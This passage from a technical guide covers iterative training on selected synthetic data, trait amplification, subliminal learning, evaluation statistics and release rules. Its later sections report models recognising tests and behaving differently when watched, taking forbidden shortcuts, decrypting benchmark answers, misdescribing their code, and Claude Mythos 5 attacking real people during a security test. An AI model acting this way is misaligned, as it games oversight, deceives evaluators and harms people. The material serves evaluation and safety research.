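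One likely cause is that a model left to write its own questions mostly writes the kinds it can already answer. The researchers' method, KITE, tries to counter this in three steps:

1. Estimate the model's weak skills and ask it to write new questions that need them.
2. Make less likely words more probable during writing, so that the questions vary more.
3. Have the model answer each question ten times, and keep questions on which its plausible answers disagree to a moderate degree.

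The last step drops questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer or where its answers are scattered. Each round added 500 questions to the original human-written data, and a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checked and corrected the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model again on all the data collected so far. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. "Simple synthetic data" means questions the model wrote after seeing a few examples.

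| Model | Before training | Human data only | Plus simple synthetic data | Plus KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.20% | 72.86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 59.98% | 61.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.79% | 48.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.66% | 45.23% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.65% | 59.19% |

All five models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower when trained on human data plus simple synthetic data than on human data alone, even though a stronger model had checked the answers. Keeping the human data prevented a collapse but did not make the synthetic data useful. Models trained with KITE scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than those trained on human data alone. Without the weak-skill step, the average for Llama-3-8B fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, slightly below the untrained model. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, all four scores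 kept rising for nine rounds, by smaller amounts each time.

The gains are small, and the researchers consider only the GSM8K gains clearly larger than chance for every model. Because gpt-5-mini corrected the answers, part of the improvement is distillation from a stronger model. The average improved, but the researchers did not measure the separate skills again after KITE, so the experiment does not show that the weak skills recovered.

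Developers who select with a preference model can track accuracy on each skill after every round and add prompts for the skills where it is falling. This matters more with each round, because a model that has become weaker at a skill also produces fewer good candidates to select from.

### When several models train on each other's answers

Ferbach and colleagues studied one model in isolation, but many pipelines take candidates from several models, and web text may come from any of them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that with several models, more selection can make a model worse by its own standard.

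In one experiment, researchers trained two image models together on CIFAR-10, selecting warm-coloured images for the first and cool-coloured images for the second. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round for the first model, which raised its selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra images raised the first model's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the second model. In a setting where more of them did, many of the added images came from the model trained towards cool colours, and the same change lowered the first model's reward.

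Selection can reduce the quality it was meant to improve, even when the selected data lean in the desired direction. Suppose selection makes a text model's captions one unit more accurate but one unit less detailed. An image model learns from those captions, and the text model later learns from its images. If each lost unit of detail eventually reduces accuracy by 1.5 units, the captions end up half a unit less accurate than before selection. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind and prove that the benefit is guaranteed only if the selected data are close enough to the desired direction and the models do not influence each other too strongly.

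They also prove that such a system settles down if the share of real data in every round is large enough. The effect on each model's reward then grows at most in proportion to its share of synthetic data.

Their test on text showed no harm. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's type of input, so the models seem to have adapted to texts that their own tests did not include. The evidence that selection backfires therefore comes from images and simplified mathematics. For text, the practical lesson is to record which model wrote each candidate and which preference model selected it, so that developers can notice when two sets of selected data reward opposite things.

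### Alternating between conflicting preferences

Conflicting preferences can also be useful. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change one step in Ferbach and colleagues' loop. Before each selection, they pick one of two reward functions at random, the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*.

If people disagree about how long answers should be, for example, selection could alternate between a score that favours short answers and one that favours detailed answers, so that both kinds continue to be selected. Averaging the two scores would make repeated selection converge on the kind of answer with the highest average.

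Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model ends up with a mixture of answers that are nearly the best by one standard or the other. The share of the first kind, *a*, lies in the range

$$\frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1} \le a \le \frac{q}{1 - \kappa_2}$$

where κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much each reward function also favours the other's best answers. If each function scores its own best answers 2 points above the other's, both κ values are *e*⁻², or about 0.14. With *q* at one half, the final share is then between 42% and 58%. If the gap is only 1 point, the range widens to between 21% and 79%. With nearly identical preferences, the proof no longer rules out a collapse to one kind.

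The experiments testing this used CIFAR-10 and rewards that each favoured one class of image. Entropy measures how evenly the generated images are spread over the ten classes, with a maximum of 2.30. FID measures how far they are from real images, so lower is better.

| Preferences used | Entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Four | 1.67 | 44.5 |
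| Five | 1.69 | 35.9 |

An entropy of 0.03 means that almost every image belonged to one class, while 1.69 corresponds to about five equally common classes. Both figures are for equally weighted preferences. With two preferences, entropy fell from 1.10 to 0.79 when the researchers used the less common one 40% of the time, and to 0.04 when they used it 30% of the time. The theory predicts a 30–70 mixture when the preferences are clearly separate, which would give an entropy of at least 0.61. A minority preference therefore seems easier to lose in practice than the theory predicts.

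A small test with GPT-2, an early language model, used two target lengths as the conflicting preferences. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths of the model's answers remained. Length is easy to measure, but this result is weak evidence about variety in ideas or reasoning.

Alternation keeps only the variety that at least one preference rewards, so developers who care about several styles need a preference model or rubric for each. It also leaves the choice of style to chance, so a user who wants a short answer may get a long one unless the prompt makes clear which they want.

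### Seeded traits mostly persist or fade

Developers may also worry about traits that nobody meant to select. If a model is slightly too agreeable, its answers will be too, and a new model trained on them might become even more agreeable. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

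They gave models one of seven traits by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone
- misalignment, such as giving harmful advice
- hopelessness
- superstitious faith in luck
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misanthropy, or cynicism about human nature

The seeded model then answered open-ended requests for advice on work, health and other personal matters. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had the new model answer prompts, and repeated the cycle. Only the text carried over from one cycle to the next. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

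With SFT on chat answers, traits mostly stayed the same or weakened. With 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in longer runs it persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Traits grew only in isolated cases with very little data. For example, faith in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

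Even those cases were hard to reproduce. When the researchers kept the same seeded model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, sycophancy grew in 5 of 10 repeats and the luck trait in none. When they also retrained the seeded model, none of the repeats reproduced the original rise.

They ran a similar experiment with free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate the spread of AI-written text on the web. Only 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) amplified the trait. Some of these cases held up better when the researchers changed the training settings, although most changes still made the trait fade.

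Amplified models also wrote worse text. By the final cycles, the luckiest model produced mostly rows of lucky emojis, and the misaligned document model wrote short, repetitive insults. Developers would probably notice such faults before release.

### Preference training that continues from the last model

The main exception was DPO when each cycle continued from the previous model instead of starting again. In every cycle, the researchers used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Training then pushed the model towards whatever set it apart from the original, including the seeded trait.

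Traits grew reliably under this method across a wide range of settings, and in some runs luck and bliss reached extreme levels. The judge still rated most of the amplified lucky answers as coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. This is more worrying than the SFT cases because a model can become strongly biased and still seem to work.

When each cycle started from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. SFT that continued from the latest model did not reproduce the growth. The effect therefore seems to need both continued training and a repeated preference for the latest answers, which is relevant to whether developers should restart or continue between rounds.

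These results do not contradict Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, because no scorer selected the SFT data. If every answer has the same reward, the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same amount, so the model does not change. Imperfect copying explains why some traits faded.

Selecting answers with a preference model can make a trait more common each round if the model rewards it. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a compliment. With many candidates, that share rises to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds if the compliment adds 1 to the reward, but stays at 50% if it adds nothing. Developers should therefore worry most about traits that their preference model rewards by mistake, such as flattery, confidence or, if the judge favours its own answers, the judge's own style. Starting each round from the original model may slow this growth but would not necessarily stop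 it, because the selected text still contains the trait.

Roe and colleagues did not test SFT on answers chosen by a preference model, so they did not measure how closely a real pipeline follows this prediction. Their datasets were small, the conversations had only one turn, and the models came from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Larger and more varied training runs could give different results. However, the lack of growth under SFT is more reassuring because the seeded traits were stronger than most accidental ones and the prompts gave them ample opportunity to appear.

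### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In those experiments, a reader could see the trait in the training text. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher model obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers becomes obsessed with cats too.

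One possible explanation is that the training that gave the teacher a strong preference for an animal also slightly changed how often it writes each digit. The student adjusts its weights to match those frequencies, and the same adjustment can change its answers about animals. This is more likely when both models start from similar weights. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, found that it generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models.

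The 2026 experiments found further limits on subliminal learning. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at middle ranks (the rank controls how many weights LoRA adds) and weaker at low and high ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The trait also did not appear when a student trained with a standard system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", answered without one. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way for traits to spread.

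Developers who use LoRA still have a reason not to rely on filtering alone. A filter can remove every answer that mentions cats, but it cannot detect a teacher's strong preference for cats in a list of numbers the teacher generated. A preference model has the same limitation because it scores only the text it is given. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the teacher for unwanted traits before it generates any data, using a teacher from a different model family, or training all the weights.

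In ordinary rejection sampling, the same model writes the answers and trains on them, so it already has any hidden trait they could pass on. The risk is greater when developers return to an earlier checkpoint to remove a later model's side effects, then train it on that later model's answers. The two models are closely related, so some of the side effects could return through text that shows no sign of them. Developers should test the new model directly for these side effects, with and without the system prompt used in training.

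## Evaluating each new model before release

A new model needs several kinds of test before release, because each misses faults that another can catch. The preference model's score shows whether training worked, but only people, verifiers and unrelated judges can show whether the answers improved. Distinguishing a small improvement from chance often takes thousands of prompts. Many recent models can also detect when they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

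### Six layers of tests

| Layer | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model's own score | Whether the model learned from the selected answers | Every fault that the preference model rewards |
| Held-out judge from another model family | Whether the gain extends beyond one scorer | Biases that most AI judges share |
| Blind human comparison | Which answers people prefer | Errors that take time to check |
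| Skills outside this round's data | Whether training damaged older skills | Skills that nobody thought to test |
| Behaviour tests | Flattery, needless refusals and false claims | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Variety and length | Whether answers have become longer or more alike | Whether the change is good or bad |

Every layer of evaluation needs prompts that were not used for selection or training. The main comparison is with the old model, but a comparison with the copy trained on randomly selected answers is also useful.

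The preference score should rise because the developers used it to choose the data, so it is mainly a check on the fine-tuning. If the selected answers scored 1.77 standard deviations above the old model's average, and single answers from the new model score 1.3 above it, the new model has learned about three-quarters of the available gain. A much smaller share suggests too few passes over the data or too low a learning rate.

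In a blind human comparison, people see one answer from each model in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. It helps to run the old model against itself first. Each copy's win rate should be close to 50%, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

The skill tests should cover abilities that the new data did not train. Fine-tuning on another model's chat answers sometimes damages long mathematical reasoning, and a chat test alone would miss this.

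Behaviour tests work best in opposite pairs, because a model can pass one test by overdoing the behaviour. To test for flattery, developers can ask questions and then object to both right and wrong answers. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score if they objected only to right ones. Refusal tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer. For honesty, developers can mix ordinary questions with questions that have no knowable answer, and count false answers and admissions of ignorance separately, since a model that declines every question makes no false claims but is useless.

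Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent, the model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Testing only the legitimate tasks would have made the model look like a pure improvement. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

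To measure variety, developers can generate ten answers to each of a few hundred open-ended prompts, group the answers by approach, and calculate how often two answers to the same prompt use the same approach. If a model uses three approaches 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two answers match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If the shares become 90%, 5% and 5%, two answers match more than 80% of the time. To check the effect of length, developers can compare the new model's overall win rate with its win rate among pairs of similar length. If it wins 58% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between answers of similar length, length probably explains most of the gain.

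### Reading results that disagree

The layers are most informative when they disagree. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference score | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Win rate according to held-out judge, 2,000 prompts | – | 51% |
| Win rate according to people, 500 prompts | – | 49% |
| Mathematics test | 71% | 70% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 12% | 21% |
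| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% |
| Median length | 210 tokens | 290 tokens |
| Two answers to one prompt take the same approach | 38% | 52% |

The preference score rose a lot, but neither the held-out judge nor the human raters clearly preferred the new model. This is the usual sign of over-optimisation. The other rows suggest what the preference model was rewarding, since the answers are 38% longer and the model gives up right answers nearly twice as often. The developers could correct the preference model or select from fewer candidates. Another round with the same scorer would probably make both faults worse.

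If the held-out judge prefers the new model but people don't, the judge may share a bias with the preference model. The quickest way to check is to read the pairs on which the judge and people disagree. If people prefer the new model but a skill test gets worse, the next round probably needs more data for that skill. If people prefer the new model but its preference score has barely moved, the preference model cannot detect the improvement, so the next round will not select for it. If no measure has moved, including the preference score, the training was probably too weak.

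### How AI judges reward style over substance

Developers rely on AI judges because human comparisons are slow and expensive. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what such a judge penalises. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They then made one type of change at a time to all the answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

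| Change to every answer | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers changed the facts by hand. They made the other versions by instructing a language model to rewrite the answers while keeping every factual claim. Even so, shortening an answer lowered its score nearly five times as much as making it wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because sarcasm runs through a whole answer while a wrong fact may take up one sentence. But a developer who used this judge would learn very little about accuracy.

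The judge also gave separate marks for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Its overall verdicts closely followed its marks for style and completeness. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 68% against GPT-4, with 73% for style, 54% for correctness and 17% for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as wordy, didactic and blandly polite.

They also compared how four benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The rankings from HELM and LiveBench, two benchmarks with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking had correlations of only 0.40 and 0.51 with them. With only eight models, the true value of the 0.40 correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the altered answers. The ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena also had correlations below 0.7 with HELM and LiveBench, so part of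 the gap comes from human taste.

Current judges are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so these percentages are probably out of date. But newer judges still have biases, such as favouring their own answers. Developers can repeat the wrong-fact test on their own judge with a few hundred answers. If the judge often prefers the altered version to the original, they should use a verifier or human reviewers to check accuracy.

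A judge also needs to see the work itself. When peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the automatic graders correctly flagged runs in which the model described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code. Having skimmed the descriptions, peralice at first suspected that the graders were flagging honest runs by mistake.

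More prompts reduce random error but not a judge's bias. Developers can correct the average bias with a smaller set of human votes, but combining the judge's votes with human votes saves few human votes. A judge that agrees with 68% of human votes, about the rate Frick and colleagues found, has a correlation of about 0.36 with them. The combination reduces the number of human votes needed by at most the square of that correlation, or about 13%.

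### How many comparisons a result needs

If a model wins a share *w* of *n* comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate is roughly

$$w \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

A 52% win rate on 500 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 56%, so the new model could be a clear improvement or slightly worse. If its true win rate is 52%, a test of this size has about a one-in-seven chance of showing a significant difference.

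To choose the number of prompts, developers first decide how small a difference they want to detect. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The number of comparisons is then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \sqrt{w(1-w)}\right)^2}{(w - 0.5)^2}$$

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power.

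| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Halving the difference in win rate to be detected roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Letting judges declare a tie can reduce that number, because when two responses are nearly equal, a tie adds less noise than a forced choice. If 40% of comparisons are ties and each tie counts as half a win, detecting a 52% win rate takes about 2,900 comparisons instead of 4,900.

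Mistakes by the people judging make a real difference look smaller. If the new model's answer is truly better in a share *w* of pairs and each person picks the better answer with probability *a*, the measured win rate is

$$wa + (1-w)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time (*a* = 70%), a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,200 comparisons instead of the 190 needed if raters were always right. Giving raters more time to check each answer can therefore be cheaper than hiring more of them.

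### Why both models should answer the same questions

A win rate is a paired measure, because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. Skill tests also benefit from giving both models the same questions. If the old model gets 70% of questions right and the new one gets 72%, but each answers its own random set, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 8,100 questions per model. Much of the noise comes from one set being harder than the other.

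If both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ matter. Let *b* be the share that only the new model gets right, and *c* the share that only the old one gets right. The number needed is then

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With *b* at 6% and *c* at 4%, this gives about 2,000 questions, a quarter of the earlier number. The saving is largest when the models rarely differ, as is common when one is a lightly tuned version of the other. On a test of 1,000 questions, pairing reduces the smallest convincing gap from about 4 points to about 2.

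Results on the same question are usually correlated, so several answers to one question do not count as separate questions. If a developer collects five answers to each of 1,000 questions and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones (5,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). New questions usually add more information than repeated answers.

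### False alarms and faults that tests miss

A full evaluation may include twenty tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of finding at least one significant change when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

One remedy is to require significance at the 0.25% level for each test, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5% but takes nearly twice as many prompts for the same power. Repeating any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts, and acting only if the alarm appears again often takes fewer prompts. When nothing has changed, only one test in twenty needs repeating on average. However, the repeat can miss a real regression, so a serious safety failure should count the first time.

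The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant loss" as "no loss". In the invented results, mathematics fell from 71% to 70%. If both models answered the same 1,000 questions and their results differed on 10% of them, the interval for the change runs from about −3 to +1 points. The fall is not significant, but the interval doesn't rule out a loss of 3 points. A release rule should depend on whether the interval excludes the largest loss that the developers would accept.

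Detecting rare faults takes especially large tests. If a model behaves well on all 300 harmful prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. If users sent a million such prompts, it could fail 10,000 times.

### What changes during training

Developers can also run all of these tests on checkpoints saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for opinions, writing a test of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They collected five answers to each question from every checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand.

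In one study, researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a language model. Both datasets changed the opinions the models expressed, although neither was meant to. After SFT on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After SFT on Alpaca, it rose by only 1 point, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15. A likely reason for the larger rise with WildChat is that GPT-3.5 often gave neutral answers, which the models learned to imitate.

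On WildChat, the neutral share had nearly reached its peak after 9% of the training steps. In a run of 5,000 steps, that would be step 450, so a developer who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would see the new opinions but not how they formed.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training to the fine-tuned models, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method similar to DPO. They concluded that it changed the models' opinions very little, which is true of most of their results but not all. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points and PPO by 20, while DPO raised it by only 1.

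The researchers think preference training usually had little effect on opinions because the chosen and rejected answers in public datasets tend to express the same opinion and differ in style. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite opinions. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions when the data contrast them, but the effect depends on the method.

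These results matter for fine-tuning on selected answers because the training step is SFT. If the preference model scores agreeable answers slightly higher, training on its selections could shift the fine-tuned model's opinions even if no prompt is about them. However, Bhatia and colleagues started from pretrained models not yet trained as assistants. A later round of fine-tuning starts from a model with established behaviour, so its opinions may move less.

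Testing several checkpoints also lets developers stop before a side effect grows. They could test more often in the first tenth of training, when behaviour may change fastest, and less often afterwards. A short version of the behaviour and skill tests is enough for most checkpoints. However, the highest score among many checkpoints tends to be an overestimate. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested on a separate set of 500 prompts, the highest result will overstate the true win rate by about 3.4 points on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on new prompts.

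Safety is another reason to test early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company that uses unfinished models internally is exposed to their faults before release testing begins.

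### Tests that the model recognises

A behaviour test is useful only if the model behaves as it would with ordinary users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to check are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

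Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently on test prompts.

In its November 2026 system card, Anthropic tries to connect a model's recognition that it is being tested to its behaviour. The card covers Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For each transcript from an automated audit, an investigator examined the model's internal states and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared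 with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card hardly estimates whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Other experiments have measured how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, with mixed results. In one programming environment, peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work tentative, as it took a few days and covered only that environment. A 2025 experiment on OpenAI models had a similar result. When researchers removed signs of test recognition from a model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2%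 to 24.2%, according to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*.

Recognizing a test can also make a model's results look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose and telling it a false one both changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. Models seem to respond mainly to what they think a test is for, which fits peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured.

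Skill scores can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of the model's ability to search.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition can weaken a pass. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and a test that catches a faulty model 90% of the time and never fails a sound one. After a pass, the chance of a fault falls to 2.4%. Now suppose a faulty model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, and always behaves well when it does. It passes 82% of the time, so the chance of a fault after a pass is

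$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.82}{0.2 \times 0.82 + 0.8} \approx 17\%$$

The developers have learned hardly anything from the pass, but a failure would be as informative as before. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing in the test is real. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

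Some evaluators now state the limits of a passing result. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research without prompting, but could not rule out that recognising the test had changed their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment that a model may recognise a test without evaluators detecting it.

People often read a model's reasoning to check whether it recognizes that it is being tested, but Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this. More capable models also need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes.

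Developers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running each behaviour test with and without a line that names its purpose. They can also build tests from real conversations, with users' permission and private details removed. The model needs these checks both before and after training, because training can change how often it recognises a test. In the 2025 experiment, training against deception raised the share of runs in which o4-mini mentioned being tested from 0.9% to 5.5%. Such a change may account for part of an apparent improvement in behaviour.

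### A sample release rule

Developers should write the release rule before they see any results, or they will be tempted to excuse a disappointing one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic because scores on its biology tests rose but the company did not make clear what score would have crossed its threshold. The rule below would suit a chat assistant that already has a version in use. Its numbers are starting points and depend on the product.

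| Measure | Threshold | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge, 5,000 new prompts | 95% interval for the win rate lies above 50% | Product lead |
| Blind human comparison, 1,200 pairs | 95% interval lies above 48% | Product lead |
| Five skill tests outside the round, 4,000 shared questions each | Interval excludes a loss of 2 points on every test | Product lead, for one test at most |
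| Flattery, false claims and needless refusals, 4,000 shared prompts each | Interval excludes a rise of 2 points on every test | Safety lead |
| Most serious harmful requests, 3,000 prompts | No failures | Nobody |
| Behaviour tests with and without a line naming their purpose | Results differ by less than 3 points | Safety lead |
| Length and variety | Median length changes by less than 15%, and matching answers rise by less than 5 points | Product lead, after reading 100 answers |

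The release checks don't include the preference score because a model can raise it without improving. The model in the invented results would fail the checks on the held-out judge, flattery, length and variety.

Each of the five skill tests uses 4,000 questions so that a new model that has lost no skill is likely to pass them all. If such a model differs from the old one on 10% of questions, it has about a 90% chance of passing all five tests. With 2,000 questions per test, it would have about an 80% chance of passing each one but only a one-in-three chance of passing all five.

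The people who trained the model should not be allowed to override a threshold. Whoever overrides one should record the result, the reason and a date for reviewing the decision, and leave the threshold unchanged until the next round.

The rule also needs a limit on retries. A model that has lost exactly 2 points on a skill has a 2.5% chance of passing that test. If the developers submit ten slightly different versions that have each lost 2 points, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. They should set the number of attempts in advance and use new questions for each attempt.

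## Monitoring the released model and re-tuning it

A released model can serve people less well over time even if nobody retrains it, because its users, instructions and surrounding software keep changing. Developers need several signals to notice this, since users sometimes approve of bad answers. If the model is at fault, developers can return to the previous version, correct the training data, update the preference model or retrain from an early checkpoint. The published evidence favours keeping the data from every round and restarting from an early checkpoint, but most of it comes from small models or companies describing their own products.

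### What changes while the weights stay the same

Users' requests may change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A model that passed its tests on homework and code may handle such conversations badly. Users' expectations can also rise, so an answer that impressed them in spring may disappoint them in autumn, after a competitor has released a better model.

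Developers also change the product around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three such changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, worse for some users, although the model's weights stayed the same. One changed how much the model reasoned by default, and another introduced a bug that made it lose its earlier reasoning during a session. The third added a line to the system prompt that, according to LeadDev, limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, such as running a program or opening a file. Together with other prompt changes, this line reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

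Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first, the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

Much the same had happened in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August, but the company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

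### Signals and what each one misses

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts, rerun every week | Changes in the model, its instructions or its software | New kinds of request |
| Random sample of conversations | What people now ask and how well the model answers | Rare faults, and conversations that privacy rules exclude |
| Complaints | Faults that annoy people enough to report them | Faults that people enjoy or do not notice |
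| Corrections during a conversation | Particular answers that failed | Errors that the user believes |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Immediate approval | The views of the great majority, who never rate anything |

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit ratings, and that these users often have extreme opinions. Corrections, such as the follow-up message "No, I meant the potatoes", are much more common and also show developers what went wrong.

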